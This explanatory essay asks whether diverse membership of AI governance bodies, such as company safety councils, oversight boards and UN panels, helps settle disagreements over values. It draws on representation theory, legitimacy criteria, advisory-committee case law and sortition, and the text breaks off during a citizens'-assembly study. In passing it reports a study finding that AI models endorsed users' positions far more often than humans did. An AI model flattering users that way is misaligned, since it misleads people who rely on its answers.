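# Who Sits on AI Governance Bodies, and Whether Representation Resolves Disagreement over Values

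## Which bodies oversee AI, and what would it mean to resolve a disagreement over values?

AI governance bodies are standing groups that decide, advise on or review how organisations develop, release and use artificial intelligence. Some are committees of a company's own directors. Others are outside boards of lawyers and academics, scientific panels that governments set up, or groups of specialists who test AI models and judge the results. Most are small. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier reported in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that AI companies' ethics boards mostly had 10 to 20 members. By comparison, ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

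That mismatch is one reason people argue about composition, meaning who holds the seats on a body and how they were chosen. Academics, campaigners and some members of existing boards urge companies and governments to fill the seats with people who resemble those whom AI affects, such as people from more countries or from groups that earlier systems served badly. They expect this to lead to better-informed decisions. Many also hope it will help with disagreement over values, meaning disagreement about what matters or how much, which can remain even when everyone agrees on the facts. Whether that hope is reasonable depends a good deal on the body, the disagreement and what would count as success.

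### Four kinds of body

The boards and safety councils inside AI companies are the bodies closest to the products. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. The committee had four members when Fortune (2025) described it, and the foundation has since added Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In 2024, OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it, along with the full board, authority to delay a release over safety concerns. The chair, Zico Kolter, described this power a little more softly to Fortune, saying the committee can "request delays".

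The same company has a second body with no such power, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. It began with eight outside specialists, listed in Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the company remains responsible for its own decisions. Advice from such a body can have little effect even when its members all agree. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a plan for erotic chats, and the company kept the plan but later postponed the launch, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*.

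At Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The company intends the trust to have five trustees. They do not run the business and cannot directly fire the CEO (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*).

Multi-stakeholder bodies divide their seats among organised interests such as companies, civil society and governments. Few bodies with real power over AI fit that description exactly. The usual reference point is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review content decisions on its platforms, although its members sit as individuals rather than delegates. Meta is bound by the board's rulings on particular posts but not by its broader recommendations. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board at an AI company whose decisions were binding. They also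 noted that an outside board binds a company by contract, so the worst legal consequence of ignoring it is liability for breach.

Government and international panels mostly inform other people's decisions. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members report on the evidence and do not prescribe policy. Similarly, a commission of Virginia's legislature studies chatbots, and elected legislators then decide whether to act. Legislators across the United States introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026).

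Evaluation committees test models, or judge test results, for those who decide on development and release. More than 80 licensed mental health experts helped OpenAI build MentalHealthBench, a set of realistic conversations for scoring how well AI models respond to people in difficulty. These experts help determine what counts as a good answer, which is partly a value judgement, though they are more a pool of specialists than a committee and cannot block anything.

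| Kind of body | Example | Members | Who appoints them | Do its decisions bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company board or safety council | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Four in late 2025, according to Fortune; one has joined since | The OpenAI Foundation's board, from among its directors | Yes, on delaying a release |
| Multi-stakeholder oversight board | Meta's Oversight Board (a loose fit) | 22 in 2023, by Schuett and colleagues' count | A formation committee at first; the board itself now selects | Yes on single posts, no on recommendations |
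| Government or international panel | UN scientific panel on AI | 40 | The General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's recommendation | No |
| Evaluation committee | The experts behind MentalHealthBench | More than 80 | OpenAI | No |

Nobody in the table holds a seat because members of the public voted for them or because a lottery picked them.

### Three conflicts in one question

Suppose a company asks its safety council whether a chatbot should discuss assisted dying (a doctor's help in ending one's own life) with an adult who raises the subject. The House of Lords debated a related question in January 2026, when it considered Baroness Coffey's amendment to Britain's assisted dying bill. Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2026) records the debate. In the text UK Parliament published, the amendment would have barred AI from carrying out any function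 under the Act. It would not have covered what a chatbot tells a private person at home, which is what the council has to decide.

Some of the council members' disagreements are about facts, such as whether chatbots recognise dangerous questions and whether they simply agree with whoever is talking to them. Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and his team had clinicians score 30 suicide-related questions by how easily an answer could help someone act on suicidal thoughts, then put each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Euronews (2025) reports that the chatbots' behaviour matched the clinicians' scores for the very safe and very dangerous questions but varied for those in between, where many questions about assisted dying would probably fall. Business Standard's *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* summarises a March 2026 study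 in *Science* in which 11 models endorsed users' positions 49 per cent more often than humans did. Members who disagree about such matters can read the studies or commission a new one.

A company and its users can also have conflicting interests, even if they agree entirely on ethics. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists protection from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. Business Standard reports that Bowen Wan's parents sued the company in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to cut her epilepsy medication before her death. A chatbot that refuses to talk about death protects its maker from lawsuits, but a terminally ill user may want a straight answer. Institutions have fairly good tools for handling such conflicts: disclosure, compensation, insurance and recusal. Christiano, who also advises the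 US government's centre for AI standards, recuses himself there from everything to do with OpenAI.

And then there are values. The Independent's *I asked ChatGPT about assisted dying* (2024) is a page of readers' letters, two of which could have come from opposite ends of the council's table. Gordon Brooks feared that AI systems would suggest to incurable patients that death was better than being a burden. John Roberts, whose father had begged to go, thought that choosing when to leave the world should be a basic human right. Brooks's letter is partly a forecast, and evidence could show it to be wrong. Underneath the forecast, though, is a view about how much weight the protection of vulnerable people deserves against everyone else's freedom. OpenAI has taken a position of its own in this area by committing its models to "intellectual freedom", the idea that people should be able to explore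 and debate even the most controversial subjects. (That is a further value, and it cuts across the other two. Someone can oppose assisted dying and still want adults to be free to read about it.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that every member agrees on the effects of an open policy: out of a million users who ask, it gives 999,990 some useful information and pushes 10 towards a death that they would not otherwise have chosen. Let *w* be the number of useful conversations that a member judges one such death to outweigh. The member will support the policy only if 999,990 is greater than 10*w*, that is, if *w* is below 99,999. A member who sets *w* at 50,000 will therefore vote for the policy and one who sets *w* at 500,000 will vote against it, and evidence can't resolve their disagreement because they already agree on the facts.

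If engineers then improve the safeguards so that 10 deaths become one, the threshold rises to 999,999 and the second member changes sides. The two members now agree on policy, although their values haven't changed. So evidence sometimes ends a practical dispute between people who still value things differently. It would not change the position of a third member, who has no *w* to put into the formula because they hold that no quantity of useful information can justify even one such death.

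A remedy for one kind of conflict may therefore fail for another. Compensation works for conflicts over interests, but offering money to someone who thinks the policy is wrong looks like a bribe. Recusal removes a council member who owns shares, but applying the same rule to moral convictions would exclude every member, since everyone has some view about death. Voting is a reasonable way to choose between values, but a poor way to find out whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide. The kinds of conflict can also be hard to separate. A company can present its fear of lawsuits as concern for the vulnerable, and may half believe it. Even a risk assessment, which sounds technical, includes what Schuett and colleagues call normative thresholds, such as what level of risk is acceptable, and they regard these as extremely hard to define.

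### What "resolve" can mean

People who say that a better-composed body would resolve such a disagreement could have any of four outcomes in mind.

In the most demanding sense, resolving a disagreement means that members change their minds. The member who wanted the chatbot to refuse comes to believe that refusal is wrong, and would say so in private a month later. The disagreement is not resolved in this sense if that member only goes silent or gives up from exhaustion.

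In a compromise, the members keep their convictions but accept a policy that none of them would have chosen alone. The chatbot might explain the law in the user's country, decline to recommend anything, and direct the user to a doctor. Each side gets less than it wanted but can explain to its friends why it agreed. Compromise requires something the members can divide or trade, and the member who has no *w* has very little of that to offer.

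Meta-agreement means that members agree on what the dispute is about and how the options are ordered, but not on which option is best. Suppose the three policies are to refuse, to inform neutrally and to discuss freely. If everyone sees these as running from most protective to most permissive, a member who favours refusal will rank neutral information second and free discussion last, and a member who favours free discussion will have the reverse ranking. A member who ranks neutral information last, because they think half an answer is worse than either silence or candour, does not share the ordering. When all the rankings fit the same ordering and the number of voters is odd, there is one option that no other can beat in a majority vote, even though nobody has changed their mind.

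Finally, members who still think a decision is wrong may accept it because they regard the procedure as fair. Legitimacy can mean either a body's actual right to decide or people's belief that it has that right, and this kind of acceptance depends on the belief. It is more than obedience, which a company can get from staff who want to keep their jobs. A member who accepts a defeat in this way stays on, defends the body's authority to outsiders, and uses the body's own rules to try to reverse the decision.

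Any of the four can happen among the members alone. Eight advisers may reach a common view over a year of meetings, while their constituencies (the people they speak for, or are thought to speak for) attend none of those meetings and don't change their minds. Members may also disagree to the end and the public may still accept the result.

### The case for diverse membership, and the case against relying on it

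The first argument for varied membership is that it can supply knowledge a body would otherwise lack. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, show how developers lose information when they suppress disagreement. The people who label training data often disagree about whether a comment is toxic, and developers commonly keep the majority's label and discard the rest. The discarded labels may come from the people who know most about the speech in question, and the resulting systems have wrongly marked posts in African American English as toxic. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is also valuable in complex objective tasks, not only in matters of taste.

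A body can have similar gaps. OpenAI's well-being council started without a specialist in suicide prevention, according to the Ars Technica report *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. On assisted dying, a hospice nurse or a disabled person may know things about pressure on patients that a professor of computing does not. Such members may also notice when colleagues have made a value judgement without realising it, for instance by scoring every refusal as "safe". A group cannot settle a disagreement it has not noticed, so this is perhaps the best link between the argument about knowledge and the problem of values.

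Fairness provides a different argument, which gets stronger the less facts can settle the question. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, use "democratisation of AI governance" to mean bringing democratic processes into decisions about how people use, develop and share AI. They hold that wider access to AI is not good in itself, and that whether it is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it will affect. If expertise could answer a question about chatbots, there would be a case for leaving it to experts. But when the question is how to weigh freedom against protection, a company's staff have no special claim to decide, and the people who will live with the policy have at least as good a claim to a say.

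Yoshino and Lemos (2026) make the argument from trust in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They argue that overseers of AI must come from diverse geographies and cultures because the technology crosses borders and its overseers need legitimacy in every region. Users in Lagos or São Paulo, for example, have little reason to defer to a panel of Californians on how to talk about death. Yoshino and Lemos are both members of the Oversight Board, so they have direct experience of the model they recommend and a stake in it.

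A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still doubt that representation affects the disagreement itself. If the public is split over assisted dying, a council that mirrors the public will be split too. If anything ends the conflict there, it is a decision rule such as a majority vote or a veto, and the same rule would have produced a decision among quite different members. More variety may even make a decision less likely. Schuett and colleagues observe that smaller boards reach consensus more easily and that a high voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction. If the board doesn't act, the chatbot goes on doing whatever it does today, which is not a neutral outcome.

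A large chamber can debate a question of values for a very long time without deciding it. In April 2026, a member of the House of Lords lamented that the House had failed to reach conclusions on the assisted dying bill, after debating the subject several times in two decades. Westminster Brief's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* reproduces the speech. This example does not prove that debate cannot change minds.

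Choosing members can also become a dispute over values. Google closed an advisory council a week after announcing it, amid protests over who was on it. It is also unclear what a seat for "patients" would contribute to the assisted dying question, since that group could include both the patients Brooks wants to protect and the father Roberts describes. Fazelpour and Fleisher, who favour more diversity, distinguish belonging to a group from having the useful standpoint that some of its members have. Critics also worry about ethics washing, in which a varied panel with no power may lend a company's choice an authority it has not earned.

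Supporters of representation reply that moving the conflict inside the body is the whole point. There, opponents have to give one another reasons, they can bargain, and the losers have at least had a hearing. Sceptics will answer that the procedure then deserves the credit. Yoshino and Lemos set out six minimum features for an oversight body, including irrevocable funding, secure terms and published reasons, and only one of the six, global representation, concerns who the members are. The remaining dispute is narrower than it first looked, and largely empirical. It is about whether Brooks and Roberts would each tolerate an unwelcome rule more readily if it came from a council on which somebody like them had argued and lost.

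## What makes someone a legitimate representative on such a body?

A member of a safety council could be "somebody like" Gordon Brooks, the letter-writer who feared for incurable patients, in at least three ways. She could have an incurable illness, she could share his opinion of assisted dying, or people who agree with him could have chosen her and kept the power to replace her. A member can easily have one of these qualifications without the others, and people who argue about whether she is a "real" representative are often relying on different ones.

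### Four views of representation

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin separated these ideas in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), where most discussions still start. She described four views of representation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists the standard for each.

On the formalistic view, a representative is someone who holds the position under the right arrangements for authorization and accountability. Authorization is the process by which she gains the standing to act for others. Accountability covers both her duty to explain her decisions and her constituents' power to punish her. The view doesn't include a standard for judging how well she does the job. Someone whom patients' groups elect by a proper procedure is still their representative even if she never speaks at a meeting.

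Descriptive representation means that a member resembles the people she represents, and the standard is the accuracy of the resemblance. Symbolic representation concerns what she means to them, so the standard is whether they accept her. Substantive representation means acting in their interests, whether or not she resembles them, and the standard is whether the outcomes she works for serve them. (Theorists disagree about whether "interests" means what people say they want or what is in fact good for them. On assisted dying, that is a large part of the dispute.)

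Suppose a company appoints a wheelchair user to the council that is considering assisted dying. She resembles some disabled people in one respect, but disability organisations may still disown her, she may argue for a policy that most of their members oppose, and only the company chose her. Pitkin thought that people could partly resolve such disputes by making clear which view of representation they had in mind. "Partly" seems right, because two people can agree that she resembles some disabled people but lacks their authorization, and still disagree about whether she should be on the council.

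Pitkin also wrote about an older controversy over whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows her constituents' wishes, or a trustee, who follows her own judgement. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. A member who speaks for opponents of assisted dying might come to believe, after months of discussion, that the chatbot should discuss it freely. A trustee who did this would be doing her job, but a delegate would no longer be following her constituents' wishes, and they would probably want to replace her. So if members resolve a disagreement by changing their minds, a delegate can lose her claim to represent her constituents. Pitkin held that a representative must be free to act on her own judgement but should not come into serious and persistent conflict with the people she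 represents. A member who changes her mind on a moral question therefore has to persuade her constituents too, or at least try.

### When resemblance helps

Pitkin wanted constituents to choose representatives for what they do rather than what they look like. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, gave the best-known reply, a "contingent 'yes'". She agreed that representatives exist mainly to serve people's interests, but argued that in certain historical conditions, resembling their constituents helps them do so enough to justify some loss on other goals.

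Mistrust is one such condition. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh was arguably the senator most sympathetic to the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equal rights for women into the US Constitution. He suggested wording modelled on an existing amendment, but campaigners, who distrusted him, rejected it as weaker. A young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". The amendment later failed, partly because its effects were unclear, and Mansbridge thinks Bayh's wording would have made them much clearer. She suggests that a female senator in his position might have persuaded the campaigners to accept it, or reached the same decision with them after a better discussion. This is a counterfactual, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it proves it.

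Resemblance also helps when people have not yet worked out where their interests lie, which Mansbridge calls having "uncrystallized" interests. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black member of the Senate, noticed that an amendment would renew a patent on a design featuring the Confederate flag. She persuaded enough colleagues to change their votes and defeat it. The issue had not come up in politics before, so voters could not have told her what to do about it. AI raises many such questions. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, for example, probably few patients' organisations had a policy on what a chatbot should tell a dying person.

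A group's history of exclusion gives two further reasons to include its members, and both hold even if their presence changes no decisions. Where people have long doubted that members of the group can govern, seeing them govern counters that doubt. Their presence may also strengthen the group's attachment to the institution, an effect that researchers have tested in experiments.

Whether sharing an identity with a representative improves communication depends on the group and the setting. Mansbridge cites Claudine Gay's finding that African American constituents were more likely to contact their representative if the representative was also African American. When Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women, she found no such difference. So even if a company has seen one appointment improve communication with a group, appointing someone from a different group may not have the same effect.

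Mansbridge considered the greatest drawback to be essentialism, the assumption that everyone in a group shares one identity that no one outside it can have. In her example, a 16-member Illinois commission on the status of women debated a sexual assault bill that made the accused prove consent. Black women had particular reasons to be torn about such a law, given the history of lynching and police racism. The commission had one Black woman, and Mansbridge could not establish how much it discussed these concerns, if at all.

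Accountability can suffer too. A Black member of Congress told the political scientist Carol Swain that his constituents were so loyal that they hardly watched what he did. The danger looks greater on a company's council. Mansbridge's legislators face elections, and voters can use a candidate's background as a clue to how she will react to issues nobody has foreseen. A company fills the seats itself, so it can choose someone who resembles the group but agrees with management. The resemblance then makes that agreement look like the group's consent.

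Even a sincere company has to decide which groups to include. In 1981 two critics mocked an American law that required the boards planning local health services to be broadly representative. They asked whether left-handers and Lithuanians should have seats. Mansbridge replied that left-handers belong in the discussion when their experience is relevant, such as when the subject is the design of surgical instruments, and in the vote when their interests conflict with other people's. Under this rule the right membership changes with the agenda, so it suits a temporary panel on one question better than a standing board.

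She also argued that although one person can in theory supply a missing perspective, in practice a lone member may hesitate to voice an unpopular position, cannot attend every subcommittee, and cannot convey the disagreements within their own group. People often need allies in the room to develop an idea that goes against prevailing opinion. When a body votes, each interest should carry weight in proportion to its numbers. A council of eight can give proportional weight to only a few groups.

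In *"A Contingent 'Yes'" Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge was more favourable to some quotas (rules that reserve a minimum number of places for a group) than she had been before, at least outside the United States. She also accepted her critics' point that she had not sufficiently stressed situations in which only power can counteract power. This is awkward for an advisory council, because some of the groups with the best claim to a seat may need power, such as a veto or a lawsuit, more than a chance to be heard.

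### Experience and opinion are different things

Anne Phillips gave four arguments for including members of excluded groups, which she called a "politics of presence". She argued that it gives those groups role models, partly compensates for past injustice, brings up interests that others have overlooked, and increases participation while strengthening the legitimacy of democratic institutions. Only the argument about overlooked interests depends on members changing what the body discusses or decides. The other three could hold even if a council remained just as divided over assisted dying.

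Iris Marion Young's distinction between interests, opinions and perspectives helps explain why. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, interests are what determine people's life prospects, such as material resources. Opinions are their values, principles and priorities. Perspectives are social meanings that show in the questions people ask. In the chatbot case, a terminally ill user has an interest in pain relief. The belief that people have a right to choose their own death is an opinion. A disabled member who immediately asks whether a relative was in the room when the user typed the question contributes a perspective.

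Two people can share that perspective and hold opposite opinions. In Young's terms, disagreement over values is disagreement between opinions, yet a company that selects members for their experience is mostly selecting perspectives. How far selecting for perspective also selects for opinion is an empirical question. Young also warned that giving a group a seat can hide some of its members, such as when a Latino representative speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. She therefore gave up the idea that a representative's legitimacy comes mainly from similarity to the people represented. She looked instead for a continuing relationship in which people authorize a representative, see traces of that authorization in what the representative does, and then hold the representative to account.

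### Speaking for people who did not ask

Most members of AI governance bodies have no such relationship with anybody. They are closer to the charities and celebrities whom Laura Montanaro calls self-appointed representatives. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, she argues that someone becomes a representative without an election when they claim to speak for others and the relevant decision-makers accept the claim. The World Bank accepted Oxfam's claim when it included the charity in talks on debt relief as a representative of the world's poor. When *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" in 2000, it apparently assumed that the answer (nobody) settled the matter, but Montanaro treats the question as open.

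Whether such a person represents well is a separate question. To answer it, Montanaro distinguishes the claimed constituency, the people the representative claims to speak for, from the authorizing constituency, the people who can approve of her or demand an explanation. The musician Bono claimed to speak for Africans on debt, trade and AIDS, but he looked for authorization to the more than seven million members of his campaign organisation, ONE. When the two groups differ, the representative may still do some good, as when the G8 countries committed to doubling their funding for African countries. But the relationship is not democratic, and the representative may come to feel more responsible to whoever provides the money.

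A company's appointee is in a worse position than Oxfam was, because Oxfam had its own supporters before the World Bank listened to it. The appointee may claim to represent patients, but her standing comes entirely from the company she is there to question, which both authorizes her and decides whether to listen to her.

Some members never claim to speak for anyone. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that an audience can still make someone a spokesperson by treating her as one, even if she does not know or want it. A psychologist from Delhi who joined a council because of her research may find her colleagues asking what Indians think. Salkin argues that an audience may treat someone this way only if it is reasonable to believe that she knows enough, she is willing, the group has authorized her or would do so, and nothing else counts decisively against it. She admits that these conditions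 are hard to meet, and that an outsider is sometimes the better spokesperson, for instance when members of the group would endanger themselves by revealing something personal. Someone who has considered suicide may prefer that a doctor speak instead.

### Who has a claim to a seat?

Deciding which groups should have a representative is harder than judging how well one person represents a given group. Many democratic theorists begin with the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to Roman law and quote the version by Robert Dahl, who thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion. Dahl also had doubts about it. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results had profound consequences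 for their country.

Robert Goodin argues that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. He considers a rule that only the people a decision actually affects should take part in it. This rule cannot pick the participants in advance, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends partly on who takes part. Goodin would instead include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, and with an open agenda that means nearly everyone on Earth.

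This doesn't help a company choose members for its council. If a council's 20 seats were divided equally among ChatGPT's billion weekly users alone, each seat would represent 50 million people, and families, doctors and people who never use the product would still have no seats.

Weaker versions are more practical. One makes influence proportional to how much a decision affects someone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy on assisted dying affects a million ordinary users by one unit each and a thousand terminally ill users by 500 units each. With equal votes, the terminally ill have about 0.1 per cent of the influence. With proportional influence, they have a third. Other versions replace the vote with a right to speak, or with a duty on the decision-maker to study the effects on people who take no part in the decision. Fung and Gray describe a still more modest use of the principle,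 as a trigger for an investigation when a decision harms people who had no say in it.

Any of these versions needs an account of what counts as an effect. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers all interests or only especially significant ones. On moral questions, the answer determines who has a claim to a seat. If Brooks's dismay at the deaths of strangers counts as an effect on him, anyone with a strong enough opinion has a claim, and influence goes to the people who are most upset. If it doesn't count, people who oppose assisted dying but would never ask a chatbot about it have no claim, even though their values are one side of the dispute. The principle itself seems unable to settle whether such dismay counts.

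### Judging the body as a whole

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane asked what an institution such as the World Trade Organization must be like to have the right to rule. They argued that it does not need worldwide democracy, since the conditions for that do not exist, and that the consent of states is not enough, since many states are themselves illegitimate. They also did not require the institution to be fully just, because people disagree about justice, and no institution would have any support if everyone withheld it until the institution matched their own view.

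They proposed three criteria:

- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights.
- Comparative benefit: it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative should be clearly better.
- Institutional integrity: its conduct must not depart egregiously from its own procedures and declared goals.

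An institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of these criteria it meets, and the more fully it meets them. Outsiders often cannot check whether it does, so Buchanan and Keohane added requirements about information and criticism. Accountability depends on standards, information and sanctions, but the institution must also be accountable to the right people. The World Bank was highly accountable, but to its largest donors. An institution must therefore publicly justify its more controversial policies and let outsiders contest even the choice of who holds it to account. Buchanan and Keohane also presumed that a global institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights, a condition with no obvious equivalent for a company's board.

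None of the criteria requires members to resemble the people they represent, but composition can still matter indirectly. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Commission on Human Rights, which lost its credibility because states notorious for abusing human rights sat on it, including Libya, which chaired it in 2003. Each of those states was properly authorized. A rule based only on the breadth of the membership would not have detected the problem and might have made it worse.

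In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the federal government to have a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs. The act does not cover a private company's own council. The act's wording suits disagreement over values unusually well because it refers to points of view rather than demographic groups. But it does not define balance, and judges have struggled to do so.

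In *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983), campaigners objected that a presidential commission on cutting costs consisted largely of business executives and had no one to represent people on food aid. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the claim, reasoning that the commission's function was to apply private-sector management skills. Consumer groups lost a similar case in 1989 over a committee on microbes in food. The three judges wrote separate opinions. One found the balance adequate, one thought courts had no standard for judging it, and one would have found a violation. Other appeals courts have since disagreed about whether judges can review balance at all. The Fifth Circuit held in 1999 that they can, but the Ninth Circuit refused to do so in 2008, when public health groups sought representation on trade committees.

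Challengers do better when a body's members all come from one side. In *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020), a judge ruled against a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Wright*, the US energy secretary had picked five researchers, all critics of mainstream climate science, to write a report. Two organisations sued in August 2025, and the department disbanded the panel. In January 2026, Judge William Young held that the department had violated the act. The panel had also worked in private, so the case is weak evidence of how much balance the act requires.

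The 1983 case exposes a weakness in this approach. The views a committee needs depend on its function, and whoever creates the committee defines that function. An agency that wants to keep moral opponents off a committee can describe the committee's task as technical.

### Filling the seats by lottery

If the problem is that the company chooses the board's members, one remedy is to choose them by lottery, also called sortition. Conti and Seele (2023) propose this for AI ethics boards in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*. Their two-step model, "qualified informed lotteries", combines random selection with the kind of deliberation that citizens' assemblies use. They expect it to reduce the industry's influence and make it harder for companies to use a board for show. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, wants lottery-selected groups of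 ordinary people to shape how AI develops, and expects them to find common ground that a supermajority can support.

The obvious objection to sortition is that ordinary people know too little about AI. Mansbridge had a similar worry about national legislatures, and thought that replacing elected members with random ones would lose too much skill. But she had also studied town meetings in New England, and judged ordinary citizens able enough to make a random assembly plausible, if far from ideal. Advocates of sortition can add that members may call expert witnesses, as juries do. This reply is fairly strong on questions of value, but weaker for a board that has to judge whether a test of a model was any good, since members who can't follow the evidence will tend to defer to whoever explains it to them, which may well be the company's own staff.

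The more difficult objection is that a random board is unaccountable, because nobody chose its members and nobody can vote them out. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting such a group decide means asking everyone else to defer blindly to it. A citizen who disagrees with the outcome has no reason to think that the members share her values, even if they resemble the population as a whole. Defenders can reply that members with no career to protect are freer to be honest, and they can limit the board to advice. They can also reply that accountability includes giving reasons, which a random board can publish. This only partly answers the objection, because outsiders can criticise the published reasons but have no means of acting on their criticism.

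Random selection can also leave minorities off a small body. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would have nobody on a randomly chosen board of 15 about 46 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 15). On an assembly of 150, this would happen less than once in 2,000 draws. Organisers can fix this with quotas, but then someone must decide which groups get one, a decision that a pure lottery avoids. Volunteering also skews the result, since people who accept an invitation to spend several weekends on AI ethics probably differ from those who decline.

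### Five tests, and one appointment

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any member who is supposed to speak for others.

1. Authorization: did the people she speaks for have any part in choosing her?
2. Accountability: does she have to explain herself to them, and can they do anything if they are dissatisfied?
3. Scope of the constituency: is the group definite enough that one person could know its main disagreements and report them?
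4. Independence: could she oppose the company without losing money or position?
5. Power to affect the decision: what happens if she says no?

Suppose an AI company in California appoints a Kenyan health economist, who lives in Geneva, to its safety council. The company announces that she will speak for "the Global South", a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It pays her a fee and can decline to renew her two-year term. The council comments on draft policies, including one on assisted dying, but does not vote on them.

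No one in the Global South has authorized her to represent them. The company could improve on this by inviting nominations from groups such as hospice associations in several countries, but she would then represent those associations rather than the Global South as a whole. She does somewhat better on accountability, although only the company can remove her. She can publish her advice and answer criticism from colleagues in Nairobi who know her work, and her professional reputation constrains what she says.

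The appointment fails most clearly on scope. Colombia allows doctors to end a patient's life in some circumstances and Kenya does not, so the Global South has no single position on assisted dying for her to convey. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) discuss how AI systems portray social groups. They observe that group boundaries are often disputed and that it is unclear who has the authority to say when someone has misrepresented a group. The same difficulty applies to her seat, because nobody would have the standing to correct her if she told the council that the Global South favoured neutral information.

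The economist's independence is doubtful because the company controls her fee and whether she is reappointed. One of the political theorist Michael Saward's criteria for unelected representatives is that they appear to have no troubling obligations to anyone who funds or backs them. A single longer term, with a fee that the company could not withdraw, would help her meet this criterion. Suzanne Dovi, another theorist of representation, divides being present into attending, having a voice and having a vote. The economist can attend and speak but not vote, like the members of OpenAI's well-being council, so the company can overrule her.

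How much these failures matter depends on what the company says about her. If it says she joined because she knows how underfunded hospitals care for dying patients, she is there as a witness, so she needs knowledge and independence but hardly needs authorization. If it cites her approval as evidence that the Global South supports its policy, she would need to pass all five tests. She passes half of one at most, so her approval would not show that Kenyans had accepted the policy, let alone that Colombians had.

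## Does a body that mirrors a population's groups also mirror its values?

One Kenyan economist can't convey what the Global South thinks about assisted dying, because people there disagree about it. A company could respond by appointing more members until its council had the same proportions of women, older people, graduates and nationalities as its users, hoping that the council would then roughly match the users' mix of opinions too. How well this works depends on how much of the disagreement is between those groups and how much is within them. Balancing gender would balance opinion if nearly all women took one side and nearly all men the other, but it would have no effect if women and men were each evenly split.

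### A test with simulated panels

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually add quotas to the lottery, so they have to decide which attributes the quotas cover. Kalayci and colleagues investigated which attributes people care about and what happens to the ones that organisers leave out.

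In their first survey, 1,151 people in the UK chose between pairs of invented candidates for an assembly. Each profile gave the candidate's gender, age group, ethnicity, disability status, education, region and type of area. Profiles for a general-purpose assembly also gave the party the candidate supported, and those for a climate assembly gave the candidate's level of concern about the climate. In the second survey, a separate sample of 576 people chose candidates for a climate assembly from profiles that showed both party and concern. Each attribute matched the respondent's own half the time, at random, so the researchers could measure the penalty for a mismatch on, say, age as the gap between how often people picked candidates who matched them on age and how often they picked candidates who didn't.

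Party carried the largest penalty in the general-purpose assembly. In the climate assembly that left party out, climate concern carried the largest penalty. When respondents saw both, party came first and climate concern second, ahead of every demographic attribute. The question asked who would better represent the respondent as someone with a similar background, experiences and concerns. The word "background" should have led respondents to give demographic attributes more weight, although "concerns" may also have slightly increased the weight they gave climate concern.

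Demographics still mattered, and for some people they mattered a good deal. In the general-purpose task, respondents aged 16 to 29 picked candidates from other age groups 21 percentage points less often than candidates from their own. Women picked candidates of a different gender 12 points less often and men 5 points less often, though Kalayci and colleagues treat these subgroup results as exploratory. One respondent said that ethnicity, gender and disability did not make someone a better representative of them personally, but that those groups should still be present.

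The researchers also ran a simulation, because people's preferences about candidates don't show what a panel would contain. They treated the 1,151 respondents as the population and drew 250 panels of 40 people under each of four rules. The first was a plain lottery. The second added quotas on all seven demographic attributes, the third added party, and the fourth added climate concern itself. Each quota kept a category within one seat of its proportional share, rounded to whole seats.

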